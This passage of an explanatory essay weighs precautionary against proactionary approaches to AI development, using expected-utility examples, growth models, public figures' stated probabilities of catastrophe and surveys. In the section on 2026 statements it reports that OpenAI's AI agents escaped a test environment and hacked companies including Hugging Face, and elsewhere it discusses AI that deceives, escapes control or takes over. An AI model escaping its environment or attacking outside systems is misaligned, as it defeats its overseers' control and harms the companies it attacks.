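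Several proposals would require developers to show that a system is safe before they build it. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for developing powerful AI only once people were confident that its risks would be manageable. No pause followed. A California bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and a way to shut a model down before training it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence has the same structure as the Wingspread version of the principle, because the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe.

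The Institute's condition does not specify a standard of proof. A scientist who thinks slow, regulated development would carry a 4% risk of catastrophe might call that safe or unsafe, depending on how much risk she would accept. Someone who would accept a 15% risk and someone who would accept only 2% could both support the ban today, then disagree about whether scientists had met the condition for lifting it.

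## The proactionary principle

The proposed ban on superintelligence puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build it, but the philosopher Max More thinks the burden belongs on those who want to restrict technology. He wrote the proactionary principle after the Extropy Institute organised a summit in 2004. The institute promoted transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Opponents of genetically modified crops and medical biotechnology often appealed to the precautionary principle. More thought that if earlier generations had applied it widely, people would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

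### More's clauses

More's *The Proactionary Principle* starts from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, and concludes that anyone who proposes a restriction has to make the case for it. Most of its other clauses are about how to weigh that case. People should judge risks by the available science, not popular fear. They should count the opportunities they would lose by giving up a technology and the risks of whatever they would use instead. They should also treat natural risks like technological ones, so that a death from disease matters as much as a death from a new drug.

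More considers a restriction justified only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. Even then, the restriction should be in proportion to the harm, and the harm should count for less if people could adapt to it. He revised the text several times. More (2005) adds that forecasters should disclose their methods, that somebody should argue the opposite side, and that each decision should come with a trigger for reconsidering it. More (2008) adds that restrictions should be as narrow as they can be while still working.

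The proactionary principle calls for weighing costs and benefits, and it doesn't let innovators do whatever they like. Max More compares it with the common law, which makes people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He thinks precaution works more like a court order that halts an activity in advance, except that no court issues it.

More has applied the principle to AI in the same spirit. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) criticised an article by More for implying that humanity must either stop advanced AI or rush to build it. More replied in a comment that his article had listed several measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, including insurance, product recalls, and making the creators and users of AI liable for harm. He mainly objects to a central AI agency, because he expects the industry it regulates to capture it.

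Some of More's priorities conflict when the danger is extinction. He ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above remote ones, which favours curing today's diseases over preventing an AI catastrophe. But he also ranks irreversible harm above temporary harm, which favours preventing the catastrophe. In his 2008 text, he tells people to choose the measure with the highest expected value. That calculation already multiplies the harm of extinction by its probability, so giving extinction a lower priority because it is unproven counts the uncertainty twice.

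### The default in the worked case

In the worked case, racing has an expected utility of 90 and regulating has 86.4, so someone who compares only expected utilities will race. She would regulate if she assigned catastrophe a utility of −100, so weighing costs and benefits doesn't always favour innovation. The burden-of-proof clause in More's principle matters most when the expected utilities are close.

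Suppose two people have the same credences and values, but one defaults to racing and the other to regulating. Each will leave their default only for a policy that scores at least 5 points more. The table shows what they choose as state 2 (AI is safe only if people build it slowly) becomes more probable and state 1 (AI is safe whatever people do) becomes less probable.

| Credence in state 2 | Risk from racing | Race | Regulate | Higher total | Choice if racing is the default | Choice if regulating is the default |
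|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 93 | 86.4 | Race | Race | Race |
| 6% | 10% | 90 | 86.4 | Race | Race | Regulate |
| 12% | 16% | 84 | 86.4 | Regulate | Race | Regulate |
| 18% | 22% | 78 | 86.4 | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |

They disagree whenever the risk from racing is between about 8.6% and 18.6%. More evidence about AI would end the disagreement only if it moved their credences out of that range. A margin larger than 5 points would widen the range.

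A much stronger presumption is that only proven harm can justify a restriction. Under the 95% standard of proof from the previous section, someone who accepts it will race in every row of the table. They would still race if state 2 had a probability of 80%, even though racing would then score 16 and regulating 86.4.

Max More doesn't go that far, since he asks for a significant probability of harm, not proof. Most people would probably call a 10% chance of extinction significant, and they have no reason to discount it because they can't adapt to extinction. More's own clauses could therefore support regulation, as long as the rules were no broader than necessary. They would offer weaker support for a pause, which gives up far more to remove a smaller part of the risk.

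### Stronger versions

The sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska went further than More in their 2014 book *The Proactionary Imperative*. More wants to protect people's freedom to take risks, but Fuller and Lipinska want society to encourage risk-taking, which they see as part of what makes people human. They accept that many experiments will go badly, so they want the state to support people who take calculated risks and to compensate those who suffer harm.

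Compensation makes sense for a volunteer in a drug trial, who can refuse to take part and can collect the money if something goes wrong. People exposed to the risks of an AI race can do neither. More's 2008 text has a similar difficulty. It says that people should be able to make trade-offs according to their own values whenever that is feasible, which works for someone who distrusts genetically modified food and can buy something else, but no one can opt out of a 10% risk of extinction.

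Fuller also rejects much of the concern about existential risk. In an essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he compares it to Pascal's wager, as Munthe does. He thinks people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and not so weak that they couldn't recover from their mistakes. He would rather follow the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who planned how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter or half of the world's population. Fuller argues that such planning pays off even if the disaster never happens, and credits it with the internet. (The engineers who built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted to share computers.)

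If Fuller is right that people would recover from a catastrophe, the worked case should give it a higher value. Suppose that value is 40 instead of 0. Racing then scores 94 and regulating 88, so racing's lead grows from 3.6 points to 6. But Fuller gives little argument for his claim that AI could not kill everyone, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 10% has already rejected it. Their dispute is about the facts, which is a separate question from who bears the burden of proof.

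The American policy analyst Adam Thierer developed a more practical version, which he calls permissionless innovation. His model is the early internet, where people could start a website or an online business without asking a regulator. He argues that new technologies should be legal by default, and that society can usually deal with problems as they arise through courts, insurance, education and existing law. He explains in detail how to manage harm after it happens, and relies less than More does on forecasting it. As an exception, he accepts that some precaution may be necessary against threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but people disagree about whether the threat is tangible or immediate, so the exception may apply too late to help.

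The accelerationist manifestos drop most of the proactionary principle's weighing of risks against benefits. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is a form of murder. He listed existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas that have demoralised society. Like Max More, Andreessen counts the benefits that people lose through delay, but he says little about how large a risk would justify a restriction. The online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, treats technological growth as close to a goal in itself, so its supporters have even less reason to weigh it against anything else.

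Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen in November 2023 with a more selective position. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and cybersecurity, and to be more careful with superintelligence. His position restores some of what More asked for and adds the question of which technologies to accelerate.

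### The burden of proof in American policy

The US government moved the burden of proof towards regulators in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump also told agencies to review their actions under that order and to suspend or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

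The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed asking businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. It also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. These measures require regulators to defend their rules without requiring developers to show that their systems are safe.

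The Action Plan also supported research on how AI systems work and how to control them, and called for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. Max More would presumably approve, because the research and testing could produce the evidence his principle requires. But the plan didn't make developers wait for the results before releasing a model.

### Learning from mistakes

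More thinks that people learn about a technology largely by using it, and that halting progress deprives them of this knowledge. Early steam boilers exploded, and engineers learned to build better ones. Wood accepts this reasoning when failures are local, but not when they could cause global ruin. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, explains the difference by noting that governments can repeal a bad policy and rebuild after a war, but extinction leaves no later generation to repair the damage.

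A supporter of More could answer that smaller failures will come first and teach people how to avoid the large one, and for some dangers they probably will. An AI system that causes a serious accident may share a fault with one that could cause a catastrophe, and developers who study the accident could fix both. This answer doesn't work in Anthropic's most pessimistic scenarios, where AI looks safe until very late. In the worked case, people in state 1 learn from their mistakes, but people who race in state 2 can't.

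More and Wood also disagreed about how probable a catastrophe is. More's article cited a list of eight conditions that must all hold for AI to destroy humanity, including that it is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is only about 0.4%. At 80% each, it is about 17%. Wood objected that AI could go wrong in many different ways, so their probabilities add up. More replied that he had been uneasy about multiplying the conditions and had not done so in the end, and that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He kept his presumption in favour of innovation.

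### Whether delay is more dangerous

More's other defence is that standing still is also risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop this idea into an economic model in which faster growth can make humanity more likely to survive. They start with the hazard rate, written δ, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe in each period if none has happened yet. The probability that humanity never suffers one is

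S = e^(−X)

where X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time. In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v(A) when it is at level A, then

X = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stage of technological development halves the time spent there, and so halves what that stage adds to cumulative risk. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed. If it does fall, moving faster gets people to safety sooner. Stopping permanently at a level of technology that carries any risk makes a catastrophe certain in the long run.

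The hazard rate might fall because people become rich enough to pay for safety. In the fuller model, a planner can give up some consumption to lower the risk. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, so the planner accepts dangerous technologies at first and spends heavily on safety later. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for inequality and pollution. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the curvature of utility, is above 1.

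In their illustration, the hazard rate today is 0.1% a year and the probability of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped forward by ten years, humanity would skip a decade of hazard, which would lower X by about 0.011. This would multiply the probability of survival by about 1.011, an increase of roughly 0.7 percentage points.

This gain is small compared with the risks in the worked case. Suppose regulating AI delayed all other progress by ten years. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, the delay would add about one percentage point of risk, while regulating removes six. The background risk would need to be about 0.65% a year for the two to cancel out. Someone who thinks the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics is that high has a reason to race, provided that racing would make those dangers pass sooner.

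The model so far covers only state risk, which comes from having a technology, and not transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that transition risk at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress, v, raised to the power ζ (zeta). Without any safety policy, the total transition risk from a given advance is then proportional to v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, since each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens. Doubling the speed raises the risk by 41% if ζ is 1.5 and cuts it by 29% if ζ is 0.5.

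In state 2 of the worked case, AI is safe only if people build it slowly, which means ζ is above 1. In state 3, no speed of development is safe, and only stopping helps. The argument for speed therefore assumes much of what people disagree about in AI. A planner who responds well can make speed safer, because faster progress prompts more spending on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the risk. With the illustrative values β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that threshold is 5. But this result requires the planner to set safety policy optimally and to use safety measures that can protect against many experiments at once.

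Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen's manifesto means that people should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper does not support it. They also assume that all technologies speed up together, whereas an AI race could speed up AI much more than the technologies that protect people from it. In the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and could easily be high, but a high rate is not the same as the fastest possible one.

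A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* also objects that the argument may fail if the hazard rate would peak at a very high level, as it might with advanced AI. The commenter adds that people worried about extinction mostly want to spend more on safety without slowing growth. In the simplest model, a high peak is not by itself a reason to wait, because people have to pass through it eventually. Waiting helps if they use the time to lower the peak.

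Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a slowdown at an AI company. He agrees that slowing down, by itself, adds months of state risk without making any step forward safer. But the company can spend the extra time on safety research, which protects against every later model. It first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows its original development path. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts that path a year late can follow it with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety.

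In Gan's main scenario, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The company has to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and reach every milestone no more than 12 months late. One version of the plan does both and leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, even if safety research is no more productive than the plan requires. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are not estimates of the real risk.

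The plan depends on how much each month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the reduction is very small, the company can't meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Under More's principle, people who want to slow AI development would have to produce evidence that a delay would help.

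## What people who state their probabilities recommend

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatures at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter.

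A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Some people in this debate have also said how likely they think a catastrophe is. We can use their statements to check whether people who give similar probabilities favour opposite policies, and whether their attitudes to risk are the reason.

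Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed his position on slowing AI development during 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed slowing down in January but said that geopolitical adversaries made it impossible. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do.

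He also explained that a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, so nobody could have used the extra time well. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument about waiting from the section on precaution. Amodei doesn't mention any change in his values or attitude to risk.

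### Five probabilities and five policies

Each person below has stated a probability and a policy position. Some of the probabilities are much older than the policies, so the dates matter.

| Person | Probability | Event | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10% (September 2026) | AI kills all humans within a decade | Slow the race, and license AI as governments license medicines (2026) |
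| Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | 10–20% (March 2024) | AI ends humanity | Builds advanced AI, but supported Amodei's call to slow down (September 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | 25% (reported in March 2026) | A catastrophic or even existential outcome | Build more slowly under binding rules, without a pause (November 2026) |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% (March 2023) | AI catastrophe | Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and seek a deal with China (December 2026) |
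| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist | Above 90% (March 2023) | AI catastrophe | Limit computing power worldwide, and enforce the limits with air strikes on data centres (2023) |

Hinton gave his figure in a BBC interview, described in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), and News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports his call for licensing. Musk said at a conference that he probably agreed with Hinton's estimate of 10% or 20%. The Ukrainian site ITnews reported Amodei's estimate of 25% in *CEO Anthropic оцінив ймовірність катастрофи від ШІ у 25%* (2026). The last two estimates come from a list by Scott Alexander, read out on the SSC Podcast (2023), and Alexander said only that Yudkowsky "seems to think" the risk is above 90%. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) describes the policy Yudkowsky recommends.

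People who state higher probabilities mostly make stricter recommendations, as they would if all five maximized expected utility with the same values. Nobody in the table puts the risk around 10% and recommends racing. Musk comes closest, because he builds AI as fast as his competitors while saying the industry should slow down.

Five people who chose to talk publicly about the danger are a poor sample, though. People who want to develop AI faster may be less likely to state a probability. Cowen's post and Andreessen's manifesto, for example, give none.

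Yudkowsky's policy does not depend on an unusual attitude to risk. He argues that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. This corresponds to state 3 in the worked case, where AI is safe only if people do not build it. If state 3 has a credence of 90% and state 1, where AI is safe whatever people do, has the other 10%, racing scores 10, regulating 9 and pausing 60. Almost anyone who shared his credences would choose to pause, including people who like taking risks.

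### What each probability measures

Hinton has given similar numbers for different events. In December 2025 he repeated his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI takes over the world, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. News.at reports that he gave the same range for AI wiping out humanity. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for AI killing everyone within a decade. AI could take over without killing everyone, or kill everyone after the decade ends, so a precise forecaster would normally give these events different probabilities.

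Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and he uses his number to show that it is significant, unlike people who say 0% or 99%. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* So he seems to have a range of probabilities in mind, which is the case discussed in the section on ambiguity.

In the BBC interview, Hinton said, "We don't know what's going to happen. We should obviously be cautious." That sounds like ambiguity aversion. Cowen also started from the premise that we don't know what will happen, but he concluded that people should go ahead, so the two may have different attitudes to unknown odds. But a 10% risk of extinction would justify caution for many people who don't mind ambiguity, so Hinton's remark is weak evidence about his attitude.

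Amodei has stopped giving a single probability. He told CNN in September that "10%" makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* He said the risk is very low if people make the right choices and could be higher than 10% if they make the wrong ones. In the worked case, each policy likewise has its own risk. Amodei thinks that going too slowly would also make things worse, because the wrong people would control the technology, so he would give pausing a much higher risk than the worked case's 1%.

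He is right that one number hides these differences. But to know how much risk he would accept, people need a number for each policy, because "very low" could mean 1% or one in a million.

### Staying at a company or leaving it

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger did not resign, though he put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

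Coxon and Hubinger could assign the same probability to catastrophe, have the same attitude to risk, and still make these choices. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so his work made AI more capable. Hubinger's work is meant to make it safer. Somebody trying to minimise the probability of catastrophe could leave Coxon's job and stay in Hubinger's.

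In 2023 friends asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how he could defend OpenAI, where he was working. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he says he often answered that his role was to make the company's products safer, for example with watermarks that identify text written by AI. Critics may disagree about the effects of such work, because they think safety researchers help a company race by making it look responsible. A person's job is a poor guide to the policy they support, since someone could work at an AI company and want governments to halt the whole industry.

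### Slowing down or stopping

The clearest dispute about policy began on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed a law barring companies from using a new frontier model to improve later ones during the new model's first 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

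Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used. The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommended pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China, so America can't do it alone. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and a 14-day one by about two weeks.

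Lifland and Amodei each name a condition that would move them towards the other's policy. Lifland would have America resume building, as slowly as it could without losing, if China were determined to race whatever happened. Amodei says he would stop if building safely turned out to be impossible.

The worked case shows how much their beliefs about safety research could matter. Suppose two people both put the risk from racing at 25%, value catastrophe at −100 and follow expected utility. The first puts 20% on state 2, 4% on state 3 and 1% on state 4, so she thinks slow building would probably work. Regulating scores 80.5 for her and pausing scores 58.4, so she regulates. The second puts 4% on state 2 and 20% on state 3. Pausing still scores 58.4 for him, but regulating scores only 50.1, so he pauses. Lifland doesn't rule out safe AI, but if making AI safe takes ten years and regulation provides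 only two, regulation fails just as it does in state 3.

A difference in the total risk would matter less. Suppose one person puts the risk from racing at 25% and another at 35%, and both divide it among states 2, 3 and 4 in the original proportions. Pausing beats regulating for the first person if she values catastrophe below −300, and for the second if he values it below about −186. If they value catastrophe equally, they choose different policies only when that value is between those two figures, in which case the first regulates and the second pauses.

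Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* repeats Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If Amodei said yes, his objection to a pause would depend on rivals. Mowshowitz presumes he would say no, in which case the two would still disagree about the benefits of AI and about whether people can build it safely.

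Häggström has compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thought Amodei's September essay proposed slowing to about 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). His comparison assumes that a slower driver still can't see the edge. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so a slower driver would have time to learn where the edge is. Their dispute is partly about how fast researchers learn, a factual question on which nobody has good data.

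### Rivals and money

Hinton rejects the argument that the West must keep developing more powerful AI to stay ahead of China, according to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. He thinks the companies keep going because their leaders want the money. He told the *Guardian* that Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, understand the risks but don't care about them, the Hungarian site 444 reported in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026).

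Two people who agree about the odds could recommend different policies because one has more money at stake. Someone who would make a fortune if AI went well has more to gain from racing, and could accept a larger risk while still following expected utility. Money could also affect probability estimates, because people find it easier to believe that their own product is safe.

But some people have used the same financial motive to explain the opposite behaviour. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. If money explains both building quickly and asking everyone to slow down, it doesn't help much in predicting what an executive will recommend.

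Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than the motives critics suggest. Lifland's model implies that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. So a company could make an expensive gesture without slowing AI much. OpenAI's decision to pause training after the Hugging Face attack was costly, but OpenAI had just lost control of its agents, so it also had a commercial reason to be careful.

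### How much risk people say they would accept

Few people state the highest risk of existential catastrophe they would accept. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter" and, according to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten, said it "might be as high as" 2%.

Alexander's 2023 list also gives 2% for Aaronson, but as his estimate of the risk. If 2% is instead the most risk he would accept, and he shared the list's 5–10% estimate for the median machine learning researcher, he should oppose going ahead. If 2% is his estimate, we can't tell from it how much risk he would accept.

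If 2% is a limit, it is 200,000 times higher than Price's crude upper bound of 1 in 10 million, but it is below Jones's lowest cutoff for a γ of 2, which is 4.9%, and far below Bostrom's. The probabilities in the table of five people differ only by a factor of about nine. On this very thin evidence, people's limits vary much more than their probability estimates, at least among people who worry about AI.

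### Researchers and forecasters

Larger surveys show a wider range of probabilities. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It used several wordings to ask how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question was about future advances in AI generally, and 10% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way in which AI advances could end in disaster, so its probability should be lower. This suggests that many answers were rough guesses that depended on the wording.

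The survey also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make the researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. We can't tell from these totals whether the people who wanted faster progress also thought catastrophe was less likely.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why forecasters disagree, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% in the worried group and 0.1% among the sceptics. After weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so most of the gap remained.

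A gap that large can explain a policy disagreement without any difference in values. Suppose again that the danger is divided among the states in the original proportions. At 20%, regulating is better than racing even if catastrophe is worth 0, while at 0.12%, racing is better unless catastrophe is worth less than about −13,800. Two people with these probabilities who agreed on a value between about −13,800 and 0 would therefore disagree about racing only because of their probabilities.

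So how much of a disagreement comes from different probabilities depends on which people we compare. Different probabilities could explain all of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical worried forecaster in that project. They probably explain little of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland, because their reasons mostly concern what a slowdown would achieve.

### Attitudes to risk among the public

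Public surveys could separate these causes by asking the same people about probabilities, values, attitudes to risk and policies. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes close. In October 2023, AI experts and US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks from advanced AI and chose whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate development. Voters considered the risks both more likely and more harmful than the experts did, according to the summary of earlier research in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), and they wanted slower development. Because voters gave higher ratings on both scales, comparing the two groups can't show whether probabilities or values made voters more cautious. Comparing people who gave the same likelihood but different impacts would be more useful.

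The sociologist Jason Jones (2024) measured an attitude to risk directly in *Support for AI Development*. Since April 2024 he has asked 11 Americans a day how strongly they support further development of AI, on a scale from −3 to +3. They also rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. His updated paper covers 8,551 people up to May 2026. Each extra point of risk willingness goes with about 0.2 points more support, so the predicted difference between the least and most willing people is about 2 points, three times the 0.67-point gap between men and women.

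This pattern is what we would expect from the earlier sections, but it doesn't show that attitudes to risk cause people's views on AI. People who like taking risks may also think a catastrophe is less likely, and Jason Jones didn't ask for a probability. Someone who supports "further development" could want racing or strict regulation. Answers to his general question also don't separate risk weighting from utility curvature.

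Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. It rose until about April 2025 and then fell by roughly one point a year. People's willingness to take risks probably doesn't change that fast, so other things, such as party politics or news about AI, must matter too. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats starting in December 2024, just after their party won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

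Ambiguity aversion is harder to find in these surveys. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question about how predictable AI's consequences for society are. Someone may answer "very unpredictable" and still be happy to go ahead, as Cowen is, so the question measures a belief about AI rather than a dislike of unknown odds. None of these surveys combines a probability of catastrophe, a test of attitudes to known and unknown odds, and a choice among policies. A researcher could add Ellsberg's urns to a survey like the one on societal-scale risks, then check whether people who avoid the unknown urn are more likely to support a pause than others who gave the same probability of catastrophe.

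## Are these attitudes values or errors?

Suppose a survey showed that people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn are more likely to support a pause on AI. If their dislike of unknown odds is a reasonable preference, governments have some reason to respect it, but if it is a mistake, like an arithmetic error, governments would do better to help people correct it.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for a person if they don't regret it after somebody explains the decision to them without adding new facts. For example, many people read a description of a woman and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They usually feel embarrassed when they see why, so by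 this test they made an error.

### Curvature as a matter of taste

Utility curvature passes the test easily. Someone with a γ of 2 can study Jones's calculations and still say that a thousand times more consumption would be worth little to her. Her choices satisfy every axiom of expected utility, so no sequence of trades can leave her worse off for certain. Economists therefore treat γ as a taste, much like a liking for coffee. The philosopher David Hume took this view to its extreme in 1739, writing that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

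A person can still be wrong about how curved her utility is. Matthew Rabin (2000) considered someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. If curvature were her only reason, she would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Hardly anyone would refuse every such bet, so caution about small bets must come mostly from something else. A γ estimated from small bets could therefore greatly exaggerate how much a person's utility curves over the large gains AI might bring.

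### Losing money for certain

The usual way to show that a pattern of preferences is a mistake is to build a money pump, a series of trades in which the person pays for something she could have had for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, opens with an academic who prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, from A to C to B and back to A, which leaves him in the same job and $60 poorer.

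Risk weighting doesn't produce a cycle like that, but the Allais choices allow a similar trap. The woman from the section on risk weighting preferred gamble B, a certain $1 million, to gamble A, which pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99 but nothing on ticket 100. Suppose she holds gamble A, and a dealer offers to replace it with a different deal for $1,000. He will draw the ticket and tell her whether its number is below 90. If it is, she gets $1 million. If not, she can choose between $1 million and whatever gamble A pays on that ticket.

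She plans to take the million either way, which amounts to gamble B, so she pays. The dealer then tells her that the number is 90 or above, so gambling now gives her a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With r(p) = p², and $5 million worth twice as much to her as $1 million, gambling scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, against 1 for the million. She therefore gambles, which leaves her with gamble A and, whatever the ticket, $1,000 less than if she had ignored the dealer.

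Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe the same kind of trap for people who dislike ambiguity, using Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball drawn is red or yellow. For $1, the dealer will swap it for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, he will tell her so and let her bet on red or black. She pays the $1 because she plans to bet on black, and exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

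If the ball isn't yellow, her plan looks worse, because the urn may contain no black balls, whereas red has at least a one-third chance. A player who updates every probability in her set and then uses maxmin expected utility switches to red. She is then back with her original bet, "red or yellow", and has lost $1 whatever colour the ball is.

### Turning down free information

Both players could avoid the trap by predicting their own later choices and refusing to pay. But someone who does this may also refuse free information. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses a case from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. A woman can have gamble B, and somebody offers her a small payment to hear, before she chooses, whether the ticket number is below 90. She knows that a number of 90 or above would tempt her to gamble, which would turn B into A, so she turns down both the payment and the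 information. If she had accepted both and still taken the million, she would have had gamble B plus the payment.

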